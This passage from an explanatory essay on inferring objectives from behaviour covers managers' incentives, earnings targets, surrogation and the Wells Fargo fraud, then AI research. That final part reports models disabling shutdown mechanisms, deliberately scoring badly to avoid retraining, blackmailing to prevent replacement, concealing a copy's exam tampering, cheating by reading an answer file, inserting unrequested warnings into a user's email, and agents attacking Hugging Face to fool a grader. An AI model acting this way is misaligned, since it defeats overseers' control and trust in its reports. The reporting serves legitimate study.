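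Cirne knew by then what he might have to give up for control, so he probably didn't make his second choice out of ignorance. But someone who has already sold a company may need money less. His choice suggests that he valued control at that point, but we can't infer from it whether he would have given up as much for control in 1997.

An investor could learn more by offering a founder the same sum at either a higher share price with a majority of board seats for the investor, or a lower price with no seats. The investor could then reduce the lower price to find the least the founder would accept to keep control of the board. The gap between that and the higher price would roughly measure how much the founder values control, including any extra profit the founder expects from staying in charge.

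### Managers with less to fear

The managers of a large company usually own very little of it. Michael Jensen and William Meckling noted in 1976 that a manager who owns the whole firm bears the full price of a grand office, while one who owns 5% bears only 5% of it. Oliver Williamson had argued in 1964 that managers with enough freedom spend more on staff, salaries and comforts than profit requires. Shareholders can try to restrain them, partly through the threat of a hostile takeover, in which an outsider buys the company against its managers' wishes and replaces them.

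In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) studied what managers did when the threat of a hostile takeover receded. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that barred a hostile buyer, for three to five years, from merging with a company or selling its assets unless the board had agreed beforehand. Many buyers had planned to pay for their takeovers by selling those assets.

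Each law applied to companies legally registered in the state, wherever their factories were. So Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare two plants in New York, one owned by a company registered in Delaware and the other by one registered in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the Delaware company's managers gained protection, but both plants faced the same local economy. The full data contained 224,188 yearly observations of American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

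After the laws passed, wages in the protected firms rose by about 1% for production workers and about 4% for white-collar workers. Production wages had hardly moved in the year before a law passed and rose gradually afterwards, so an earlier trend is less likely to explain the rise. Productivity and return on capital fell.

The most informative result is that protected firms' overall size didn't change significantly. Managers who wanted to build empires should have used their new freedom to expand. Protected firms did close fewer old plants, as an empire builder would, but they also opened fewer new ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers may prefer to avoid difficult decisions, and recalled the economist John Hicks's remark that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Higher wages fit this explanation if managers paid them to avoid conflict with their workers.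 They would also fit a bargain of the kind Cyert and March described, in which shareholders had lost some of their power and employees gained from it.

Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, used the same thirty laws to test whether competition restrains managers. Across 10,960 companies, operating income averaged about 7.4% of assets, and this measure of profitability fell by 0.6 percentage points after the laws. The fall was 1.5 points in the least competitive fifth of industries and only 0.1 in the most competitive fifth. Costs for supplies, wages and overheads rose only in the less competitive industries. Again, there was no sign that managers spent more on expansion or bought more companies.

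Since managers can manipulate reported profit, Giroud and Mueller also checked whether the fall was only on paper. They found no change in the accounting adjustments managers typically use to do this. When a law passed late in a company's financial year, that year's profit barely fell, as one would expect if the firm's real performance was changing.

These results partly support Friedman. Where competition is strong, managers seem to have little room to pursue anything but profit, so his assumption that firms act as if they maximise profit is a good guide to what they do. Managers' own preferences show only in industries sheltered from competition, where the theory predicts less well.

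All of this assumes that the laws changed how safe managers were, which later researchers have questioned. Companies already had another defence, the "poison pill", which lets a board dilute a hostile buyer's stake by selling cheap shares to the other shareholders. Many lawyers think that once courts had approved it, the new laws added very little. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, showed that a law's effect on a company depends on the state's other laws, the company's own defences and court decisions. They also found that the laws weren't outside events for many companies, although the method requires them to be. Bertrand and Mullainathan themselves mention that executives at the bus company Greyhound practically wrote the Arizona law.

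In *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, Baker (2025) repeated the standard analysis with current statistical methods and found little evidence that the laws consistently affected what firms did. If he is right, the evidence for the quiet life is much weaker, and so is the evidence against empire building, because the laws may not have given managers any new freedom to expand.

An average effect close to zero could also hide differences between firms. In a review of research on takeover defences, Karpoff and Wittry report that these defences have both costs and benefits, which vary between firms and over a firm's life. One manager may use the protection to avoid closing a failing plant, while another may use it to finish a slow project that a buyer would have cancelled.

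### Mistakes that look like motives

Firms also give up profit with no obvious benefit to anyone. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) studied prices at 73 American chains of food shops, drugstores and general stores. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their shops, although customers were much more sensitive to price in some places than in others. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that this cost the median chain about $16 million a year in profit, compared with setting the most profitable price in each shop.

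This loss looks more like a result of inertia than of a wish to treat customers equally. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also compared the chains with each other, and found that differences in their average prices were broadly what profit maximisation would predict. A chain with another objective should depart from profit maximisation there too. The managers seem to want profit and set a sensible general level of prices, but don't get round to adjusting it shop by shop. People in the industry often mentioned such inertia, along with a worry that varying prices would damage the brand. If that worry is justified, the chains may have lost less than the estimate suggests, or nothing.

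Professional American football is a useful case because we largely know the objective, which is to win. The rules are also fixed, and anyone can look up every play. Romer (2006) used it in *Do Firms Maximize?* to test whether organisations under intense competition make the choices that best serve their objective.

A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If three have failed, it can use the fourth to try for the remaining distance, or it can kick. A kick either gives the ball to the other side far down the field or, from close enough, can score three points. Trying for the distance is the better choice when

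P(success) × value of success + P(failure) × value of failure > value of kicking.

Romer estimated these values from about three seasons of games. He concentrated on first-quarter choices, when maximising a team's expected lead in points is nearly the same as maximising its chance of winning.

For example, a team two yards from the goal line is clearly better off trying for a touchdown than kicking. A kick is almost certain to score three points. A touchdown is worth about seven points and the attempt succeeds about three times in seven, so it also averages three points. But if the attempt fails, the opponents start in a bad position, next to their own goal line, whereas after a successful kick they start much further forward.

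Teams kicked about nine times in ten when Romer calculated that going for it was the better choice. He estimated that a typical team would win about one more game every three seasons if it chose better. The gain is modest, but teams spend large sums on players for gains of a similar size.

Someone who knew nothing about football might infer from these choices that teams value kicking for its own sake, or prefer a small, certain score to winning. Nobody believes that, so the choices are better explained as mistakes. A company that passes up profit could also be making a mistake. Like Alchian's loafing runners, teams that all make the same mistake don't lose to one another because of it, so competition hadn't removed the error from football.

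Football isn't a perfect control, though, because the coach makes the choice. Fans and owners may blame a coach more for a failed gamble than for a cautious kick followed by defeat. A coach who wants to keep his job could therefore kick even when going for it would give the team a better chance of winning. Teams have become much more willing to go for it on fourth down since the late 2010s, as calculations like Romer's became familiar. Coaches may have learned from these calculations that they were kicking too often, or the public may have learned not to blame them for gambles that fail.

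A firm's behaviour can show that it isn't maximising profit as a researcher calculates it, and can sometimes be evidence against a particular alternative, such as growth. It seldom shows whether the managers wanted something else or made a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't settle this. A researcher can learn more by telling managers what a policy costs and watching what they do next. If a supermarket chain starts varying its prices after seeing the $16 million figure, its uniform prices were probably a mistake. If it keeps them uniform, it may have another objective, or it may not believe the figure.

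### What the law lets managers do

Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, argues that managers of American companies have never had an enforceable duty to maximise profit for shareholders, although many American legal scholars have held that they must do so within the limits of other laws. When he wrote, no state had a statute imposing such a duty, and every state had one allowing companies to make unprofitable donations.

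Most of the managers' freedom comes from the business judgment rule, under which American courts generally decline to second-guess business decisions. Suppose a timber company could legally make more money by felling an entire forest, but its managers leave much of it standing. They can say that this protects future harvests or customers' goodwill, and so is more profitable in the long run. Elhauge argues that courts defer to managers because judges can't reliably work out which decisions maximise profit. A judge trying to enforce a duty to maximise profit would face the same difficulty as an economist trying to infer a firm's objective from its decisions, and would have less data and limited time.

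The law limits how much profit managers may give up, and the sacrifice has to benefit people other than the managers. Two timber companies with the same legal duties can still manage their forests quite differently.

Elhauge also considers a case in which a rival known for felling whole forests offers to buy the company for far more than its share price. The offer makes it hard for the managers to maintain their usual explanation that conservation is the most profitable policy. He thinks they may still refuse in order to protect the forest. If they do, an observer can be fairly confident that they aren't simply maximising profit for shareholders, but they may be trying to protect their own jobs as well as the forest.

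## Surveys and experiments on managers who work to a measure

When researchers can't infer managers' objectives from their decisions, they can ask them. In the 1930s two Oxford economists, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, asked businessmen how they set prices. They questioned 33 manufacturers, three retailers and two builders, according to *Theory of Full-Cost or Average Cost Pricing* (Kishore, 2020). Most said they worked out a product's full average cost, added an allowance for profit, and charged the result because it was the right price. A firm that maximises profit would instead compare the cost of one more sale with the revenue it brings in. Nitzan (1992) describes the businessmen as using imprecise rules of thumb and being quite indifferent to maximising profit.

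The economist Fritz Machlup replied in 1946 that people can follow a rule they can't state, as a driver does when overtaking a lorry. Friedman later made much the same point with the example of a billiard player.

Suppose the ferry company's owner says he charges three times what a passenger costs him. In the earlier example, where each passenger costs £20, his rule gives the most profitable fare, £60. He may have settled on three times the cost because charging twice or four times the cost made less profit. In that case his answer is true, and he is also maximising profit.

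If the cost then rises to £30, the rule gives £90, but the most profitable fare is £65. An owner who keeps to the rule makes £600,000 a year before fixed costs, instead of £1,225,000. An owner who drops the rule was probably using it only as a means to profit. Without a test of this kind, Machlup's reply protects the theory too well, because no answer to a questionnaire could count against it. Two decades later, in *Theories of the Firm*, Machlup thought the dispute had produced no clear winner.

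Managers' own accounts are therefore better evidence of the procedure they think they follow than of its purpose. An answer is also weaker evidence of an objective if people with other objectives would be likely to give it too. Almost any executive will say that the company puts its customers first, so the statement is little evidence that it does. An executive's admission of damaging the company to hit a target is stronger evidence, because few people would say so if it were untrue.

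### What financial executives admit

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal collected admissions of this kind from senior financial executives in the United States for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). They emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of a professional organisation and left paper copies on the chairs at a conference. About a tenth of the people they approached replied, from 401 firms. Most of the analysis covers the 312 firms they could identify as publicly traded. They also interviewed 20 executives.

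Executives were asked what their company might do, within accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said it would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. The second figure is more informative because the question stated that the delay would lose value, whereas cutting wasteful advertising may help a company. In answer to another question, 78% said they would give up value to make earnings smoother.

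Graham and colleagues also asked the executives to estimate how likely their company would be to go ahead with a project that returned 16%, if the company needed only 12% to cover the cost of its capital. The project would reduce the current quarter's earnings by ten cents a share, and analysts were forecasting $1.90.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average chance of going ahead |
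|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The first two rows differ by only ten cents of earnings, but that difference determines whether the project makes the company miss the forecast. From the first row to the second, the share of executives who were certain their company would go ahead fell from 45% to 18%.

The last row has the lowest figure, which surprised Graham and colleagues. If hitting the forecast were all that mattered, the last row should look like the first, since a company 50 cents short has missed the forecast anyway. Executives may also want to keep a miss small, or be more cautious about new projects when business is bad.

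Asked why targets matter, 86% of the executives said that meeting them builds credibility with investors, 82% that it supports the share price, and 77% that it helps managers' reputations. Only 40% said it helps employees earn bonuses. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Another compared a small miss to seeing one cockroach, which makes people assume there are hundreds more behind the walls.

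If investors react like that, an executive who cares about the company's long-term value might still reject the project as the lesser of two evils. Earnings would then be an instrumental goal, like the ferry company's cash reserve, and the desire to hit the target wouldn't show whether the executive's final goal was the company's value or a secure job. The stated reasons can't settle this either because, as Graham and colleagues point out, executives may find it easier to admit to worrying about the share price than about their bonuses.

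Only 8% of the executives said their company would change its accounting assumptions, though a company that wanted only a higher figure would start there, because it could raise the figure without giving up anything real. One executive explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but can't easily challenge an ordinary business decision. The survey took place in 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when executives had good reason not to admit to adjusting the books. In a later survey by Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2013), 169 finance chiefs were asked about companies in general and estimated that about a fifth use legal accounting choices to misrepresent their performance in any given period.

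Graham and colleagues suggest that their figures may be a lower bound, because people don't like to confess to destroying value. But 15 of the 20 executives they interviewed thought that every company would or should take such steps, as long as they were legal and not too costly. Executives may have been less reluctant to admit to something they considered normal. In a follow-up article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal concluded that companies lose more value by striving to hit earnings targets than investors had lost in recent well-known frauds. The article draws on the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation.

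### Taking the measure for the goal

The executives in the survey seem to know they are giving something up, but other managers may stop distinguishing a measure from what it stands for. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this *surrogation* in *Lost in Translation*. For example, a shop manager responsible for keeping customers satisfied may come to treat the score on a customer survey as if it were satisfaction.

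Surrogation is hard to distinguish from self-interest. Suppose one boiler operator earns a bonus for the needle reading, and another has watched the needle for so long that he no longer thinks about the steam. When the needle jams at 50, both stop tending the boiler. If a colleague points out that the pressure could be anything by now, the second operator goes back to work, but the first does not if he cares only about the bonus.

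Choi and colleagues carried out two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. The results supported their predictions that it is most common when a manager's pay depends on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less common when pay depends on several measures of the same aim. They based these predictions on a psychological theory that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager trying to judge whether customers are satisfied may instead answer the easier question of what the satisfaction score was. When several scores disagree, the manager may remember that none of them is satisfaction itself.

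A further experiment, in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), tested whether managers surrogate less if they help choose the strategy. They did, but only if they actually made the choice. Deliberating about the strategy didn't reduce surrogation, which was surprising because deliberation should also remind people what the measures are for.

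Pay can't be the whole explanation, because the experiment in *Surrogation* found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when it didn't affect their pay. This is better evidence of a change in how people think, since someone who earns money from a score may chase it while knowing what it leaves out. The experiment also supported the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that more flexible measurement systems reduced surrogation in product innovation when the business environment was changing quickly.

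Experiments like these can show that surrogation happens and what makes it more likely, but not how common it is in companies. Managers in real firms have years to notice that good scores no longer go with good results, but also to get used to the scores.

### Paying for one task out of two

A manager who never confuses the measure with the goal may still neglect what the measure leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991 with a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

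Suppose a bank employee splits the day between opening accounts, which the bank can count, and advising customers, which it can't. The bank gains £40√s from s hours on accounts and £40√a from a hours on advice, so each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before.

| Pay | Hours on accounts | Hours on advice | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 4 | 4 | £160 |
| Salary and commission on accounts | 8 | 0 | £113 |
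| The same, with two hours of overtime | 10 | 0 | £126 |

An employee on a fixed salary who finds both tasks equally tiring has no reason to ignore an instruction to divide the day evenly. Once the bank pays a commission, every hour of advice costs the employee money, so even a tiny commission ends the advice. A larger one may persuade the employee to stay late, but the bank still gets less than it did from a shorter day without commission, and has to pay the commission too.

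The theorems on proxies describe a similar loss, but in them the optimiser's only objective is the proxy. Here the employer may want both tasks done, and the employee may care about accounts only for the money. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, it may be best to offer only a weak incentive, or none, for the measurable one. Another solution is to divide the work, so that one person opens accounts on commission and another gives advice on a salary.

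Employees often take some pride in work that nobody measures, so they rarely drop it entirely, but there is evidence that they do less of it. *Incentives for Lawyers* (2017) describes a study of Australian workers, mostly in manufacturing, who helped one another less when promotion depended on individual performance.

The model's prediction can also fail. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found that paying people by the quantity they produce can also improve quality. Their explanation is that workers don't know how closely the employer can check their work, and take payment by quantity as a sign that it can check well. An employee who neglects unmeasured work must therefore both want the money and believe that nobody will notice.

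### What Wells Fargo was after

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, told the public in 2012, "We start with what the customer needs". The US Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* contrasts this statement with how the bank's branches worked. The bank's favoured measure was *cross-sell*, roughly the number of its products per customer household, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013.

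Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four independent directors oversaw with the help of a law firm, describes how senior leaders set sales targets that they expected only half the regions to meet. Frequent reports ranked regions and districts against one another. In early 2012, an employee who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800.

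Employees opened accounts without customers' consent, forged signatures and sold people products they didn't need. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts. Between January 2011 and March 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for breaking its sales rules.

The bank had tried a second measure, the *funding rate*, which was the share of new accounts that customers had put money into. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, a sign that something was wrong. But once funding counted towards sales credit and bonuses, some employees moved customers' money into the new accounts themselves. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to keep branches above the required 87.5%, and warned of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Using several measures may reduce surrogation, but it doesn't stop people from deliberately gaming them.

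Surrogation doesn't seem to explain what these employees did. Some replaced customers' phone numbers with false ones so that the bank couldn't ask those customers how satisfied they were. These employees expected a poor score, so they knew that a good score was different from a satisfied customer. The law firm reviewed 1,341 records of people who had been dismissed or had resigned, and found that they often blamed pressure to sell and infrequently mentioned bonuses. Blaming pressure could be an excuse, as the Wells Fargo report acknowledges, but other evidence also pointed to pressure. Many employees believed that they could lose their jobs if they missed their targets.

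The aims of the bank's leaders are harder to establish. A federal prosecutor said the bank had traded its reputation for "short-term profits". But the unused accounts cost the bank money, and customers paid no fees on the vast majority of accounts they never funded. The leaders may still have been pursuing profit if they thought the bank had to accept bad accounts to get good ones. According to many witnesses, Matthew Raphaelson, who was responsible for the sales targets, considered it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one.

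The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, said in *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors* (2020) that the bank wanted investors to keep relying on the cross-sell figure even though unused, unneeded and unauthorised accounts had inflated it. The directors' investigators calculated that removing all the accounts they had identified as unfunded or possibly unauthorised would have lowered the figure by at most 0.04 in any quarter, which is a small gain for so much fraud. However, the calculation left in accounts that customers had funded but didn't need, and even a small change could affect the trend. Without the suspect accounts, the figure would have been flat in the last quarter of 2012, when the bank reported a rise.

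The directors thought the leaders were too attached to a sales model that had worked for years to see that it was causing the fraud. When John Stumpf, the chief executive, learned in 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1% of its branch workforce each year for sales violations, he took this as a sign that the other 99% were behaving well. But according to the report, the 1% included only those who had been caught.

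Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, is a more puzzling case. In 2004 she had warned Stumpf that looking at one metric alone would invite "low value, unfunded bad cross sell", so she understood the difference between the measure and the goal then. If she later lost sight of it, helping to choose the strategy didn't protect her, although the experiment by Choi and colleagues might have led us to expect that it would. Or she may have understood the difference all along and been protecting her record.

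In 2012, regional managers asked the bank to stop rewarding staff for selling customers a second current account. Tolstedt didn't agree even to a trial until 2016. The leaders knew about the poor-quality sales and rejected a way to reduce them, which is good evidence that they weren't putting customers' needs first. But they would have made the same choice whether they wanted to make a profit, keep the cross-sell figure rising or defend a model they believed in.

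The people who offered these explanations also had their own interests. The SEC's job is to protect investors, and the directors were investigating a company they had supervised. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the directors' report missed the root causes and neglected the board's own role. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, and her lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017).

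The bank's top branch managers had known about the misconduct since 2002, but the bank did not announce an end to its sales targets until September 2016, five days after public settlements with regulators and the city of Los Angeles. The timing suggests that the bank acted more because of the harm to itself than the harm to its customers. However, the directors say they learned only from those settlements how many people the bank had dismissed. If so, the decision may have changed because people with different information were making it, rather than because the bank's objective had changed.

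## Investigations of why an AI system acted as it did

Nobody can rerun 2012 to find out whether Tolstedt would have agreed to a trial if investors hadn't been watching the cross-sell figure. Researchers can run a similar test on an AI system by putting it in the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail and counting how often it acts in the same way. They can often also read its *written reasoning*, the working notes that many models write before they act. Researchers have used both kinds of evidence in a dispute about why some models resist shutdown.

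### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer they could control. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. Some disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism. The rate of interference reached 97% in the worst case, even when models were explicitly told not to interfere.

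A model might do this because it values its own survival. It might instead be trying to finish the problems, which it can't do once the machine is off. Or its instructions to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown might conflict, without making clear which matters more to the user.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to separate these explanations by running their own version of the experiment. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had no advance warning, it went straight ahead with the shutdown in only 7% of runs. However, the researchers counted anything else as resistance, including attempts to save its work or hand in its answers early. They then varied the situation and ran each version 1,000 times.

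| Situation | If it puts survival first | If it puts the task first | If its instructions are unclear | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | Resists | Resists | Sometimes resists | 84% |
| Told that allowing a shutdown matters more than the task | Resists | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| Told this, and that a newer model will replace it | Resists | Resists | Complies | 100% |
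| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | Complies | 100% |

Unclear instructions are the only explanation that fits every row. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations. Gemini's written reasoning supported the same explanation. When it had the advance warning and still didn't comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might well assume that the real puzzle was to get the key anyway.

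These results are evidence against a strong drive to survive, but not against a mild one that clear instructions can override, as the DeepMind researchers acknowledge. Gemini may also have detected that the threat to wipe it wasn't real, in which case its behaviour is little guide to what it would do under a real threat.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance without ending it. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their experiment, it worked less well than their own wording. The two groups therefore agree that models interfere with shutdown, and that the wording of the instructions strongly affects how often they do so. Schlatter and colleagues also describe the models as acting to complete their task, and in their title they attribute the resistance to the unfinished task rather than to a wish to survive.

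Confusion may not fully explain this behaviour, because a model that interferes in 97% of trials after being explicitly told not to seems to be doing more than misreading its user. Schlatter and colleagues were also surprised to find that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. The DeepMind researchers tested only three models, so their explanation may not hold for the others.

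The models' behaviour in an earlier Anthropic experiment is harder to explain by unfinished work. Most of them resorted to blackmail to prevent their replacement, even though they had no explicit goal and the new model would have had the same priorities. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this came from a wish to survive, from bad reasoning or from suspicion that the situation wasn't real.

In the online discussion of DeepMind's results, critics argued that the behaviour matters whichever explanation is right. Because of instrumental convergence, a model with almost any task has a reason to stay switched on. It doesn't need a goal that persists between conversations, because it can work out the advantage of staying on in each one. Users can forbid one kind of interference after they have seen it, but they can't list every harmful shortcut in advance.

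One of the DeepMind side replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goal from its instructions, users can add that its creators' approval comes first, which they can't do if the model has its own goal in every conversation. The critics doubted that such a general instruction would have stopped the interference in Palisade's experiment. The DeepMind side agreed, but said this was only because the model couldn't tell what its user intended in such an odd situation.

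The evidence better supports DeepMind's explanation of what Gemini was pursuing. But the explanation isn't very reassuring, because users often give unclear instructions without realising it.

### Changing one detail at a time

The DeepMind researchers used *counterfactual* tests, in which an experimenter changes one feature of a situation and sees whether the behaviour changes. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues applied the method to several kinds of suspicious behaviour.

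In one experiment, behaviour that looked like self-preservation nearly disappeared when researchers clarified what the user wanted. The model DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that developers would not deploy any model that scored above 50% and would train it to forget what it knew. It deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs, and its written reasoning was full of confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. When the researchers made clear that the user wasn't asking for this, the rate fell to 4.2%. For OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero.

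Singh and colleagues' most detailed case had several causes. They asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to improve an email inviting investors to fund a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review, from which the model could learn that the biggest client was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email, which they call whistleblowing. When they replaced the review with harmless material, the model never added a warning. They then made smaller changes.

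| Change | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The client monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention that the model is working with little supervision | 51% |
| The investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| A legal assessment finds everything lawful | 56% |
| The company would probably collapse if investors knew | 57% |
| The company is in Sweden | 59% |

Removing the abuse of people had about three times the effect of removing the financial or legal risk, so ethical concern seems to be the main cause. Other causes also contribute, since the model still gave a warning in about a third of runs without the abuse. The warning rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several causes together.

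Those combined changes also showed that the company's country mattered, which an investigator who tested each cause only on its own would have missed. With everything else in place, moving the company to Sweden made little difference. After the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the move still lowered the rate only from 18% to 13%. But once they had also removed a hint that the company was misrepresenting its business, it cut the rate from 19% to 3%. Similarly, taking one of two safety valves off a boiler may have no visible effect until the other one sticks.

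The recipient mattered even more than the ethics. The model gave a warning in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 65% for new investors, 56% for a possible buyer, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If its aim were simply to expose the abuse, it should have warned the reporter and the regulator often. Singh and colleagues conclude that its aim was to protect people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. This fits the figures, although the model may also have treated a warning about surveillance as out of place in a letter to a landlord.

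The two findings are compatible if the abuse gives the model something to warn about and the recipient's stake affects whether the model warns them. A simple label such as "ethical" or "protective" would be a poor predictor of its behaviour.

The method can also distinguish between motives that nobody would have thought of beforehand. In another test, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself, which had secretly made an exam too easy so that nobody could use the results to choose a model for autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note came from a human developer who had done the same thing for the same reason. Opposition to weapons can't explain that difference. Greater trust in its own copy doesn't seem to explain it either, because R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar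 rates in both cases (12.2% and 16.6%). In its reasoning, R1 often argued that it was the same model and should act consistently. The effect also depended on the note's wording, as R1 concealed the tampering much less when the note no longer ended with a hope that the reader would understand.

Singh and colleagues stress that it is hard to know what an edit has changed. Replacing people with vehicles removes the human rights abuse, but it presumably also makes the company a safer investment. When they read the model's reasoning, they often found that it had interpreted an edit in an unexpected way, and they had to try again. Some results remain unexplained. In a version where the surveillance helped a government clear people off land, a general statement that everything was lawful lowered the rate from 62% to 33%, while citing specific laws lowered it only to 46%.

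The investigators had no known answer to check their conclusions against, unlike researchers who plant an objective in a model themselves, so they looked for agreement between different methods. They think that they can sometimes find a cause when one simple factor is decisive, but that complicated cases are much harder.

### The reasons models give

Singh and colleagues tried the much quicker method of asking a model why it did something. They had Kimi K2.5 write a note explaining each change to the email. When it added a warning, it cited investor protection in 100% of its notes, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Ranking its motives by these figures would put ethics last, although removing the ethical problem had by far the largest effect of the three.

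Each of the concerns in the notes did affect the model's behaviour, but the notes were a poor guide to how much each one mattered, because a model can mention every respectable reason without choosing among them. When asked to rank its top five motives, the model most often put human rights first, in agreement with the experiments. The notes also changed with the situation. With vehicles in place of people, the model stopped mentioning human rights, and the share of notes citing any ethical reason fell from 84% to 26%.

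Models can also rate their own conduct more favourably than the same conduct by others. Singh and colleagues gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. The model could also find out which file held the answer, and it read that file in 76.8% of runs. When asked afterwards whether this was a legitimate solution, it said yes about 80% of the time, but it never said yes when the researchers described the same behaviour in the third person.

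The system's behaviour explained its cheating better than its excuse did. It cheated less as the hints became more reliable, and in only 8.1% of runs when they were perfect. So it cheated mostly because playing honestly didn't guarantee a win.

Reasoning written before an action has an advantage over an explanation given afterwards, because it can help cause the action. Singh and colleagues tested this with R1. Whenever it wrote a sentence about its earlier copy, they discarded the sentence and had it write another. With these replacements, R1 concealed the tampering in 33.0% of runs instead of 46.9%, so the discarded sentences contributed to the concealment but didn't fully account for it. Someone reading only the reasoning couldn't have told how much they contributed.

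### Agents that wanted to know how they were graded

An incident is harder to interpret than an experiment, which can be designed to separate one motive from another. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of thousands of AI agents. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

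METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how an automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. They weren't trying to steal the answers, which they could already work out. But they believed the grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw, and many had a task that was impossible to solve that way.

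The agents were wrong about the grading. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. An observer who knew this but nothing about the agents' beliefs would have struggled to explain the attack as an attempt to score well. An observer has to infer beliefs and goals together, as with the boiler operators who don't know that the needle has stuck.

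METR inferred the motive from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. It had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
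| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To see whether anything useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The AI system judged that understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other attempts for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these judgements carefully and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might study other attempts to learn how the grader had treated them. METR's conclusion about the main motive is plausible, but most of the agents were interested in solutions too, so it would be too strong to claim that they didn't want answers.

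The agents' reasoning was particularly useful for interpreting their search for login details, because such details would help with almost any goal. The agents usually connected the search to the tests they were trying to pass, or to the other agents' attempts to pass them.

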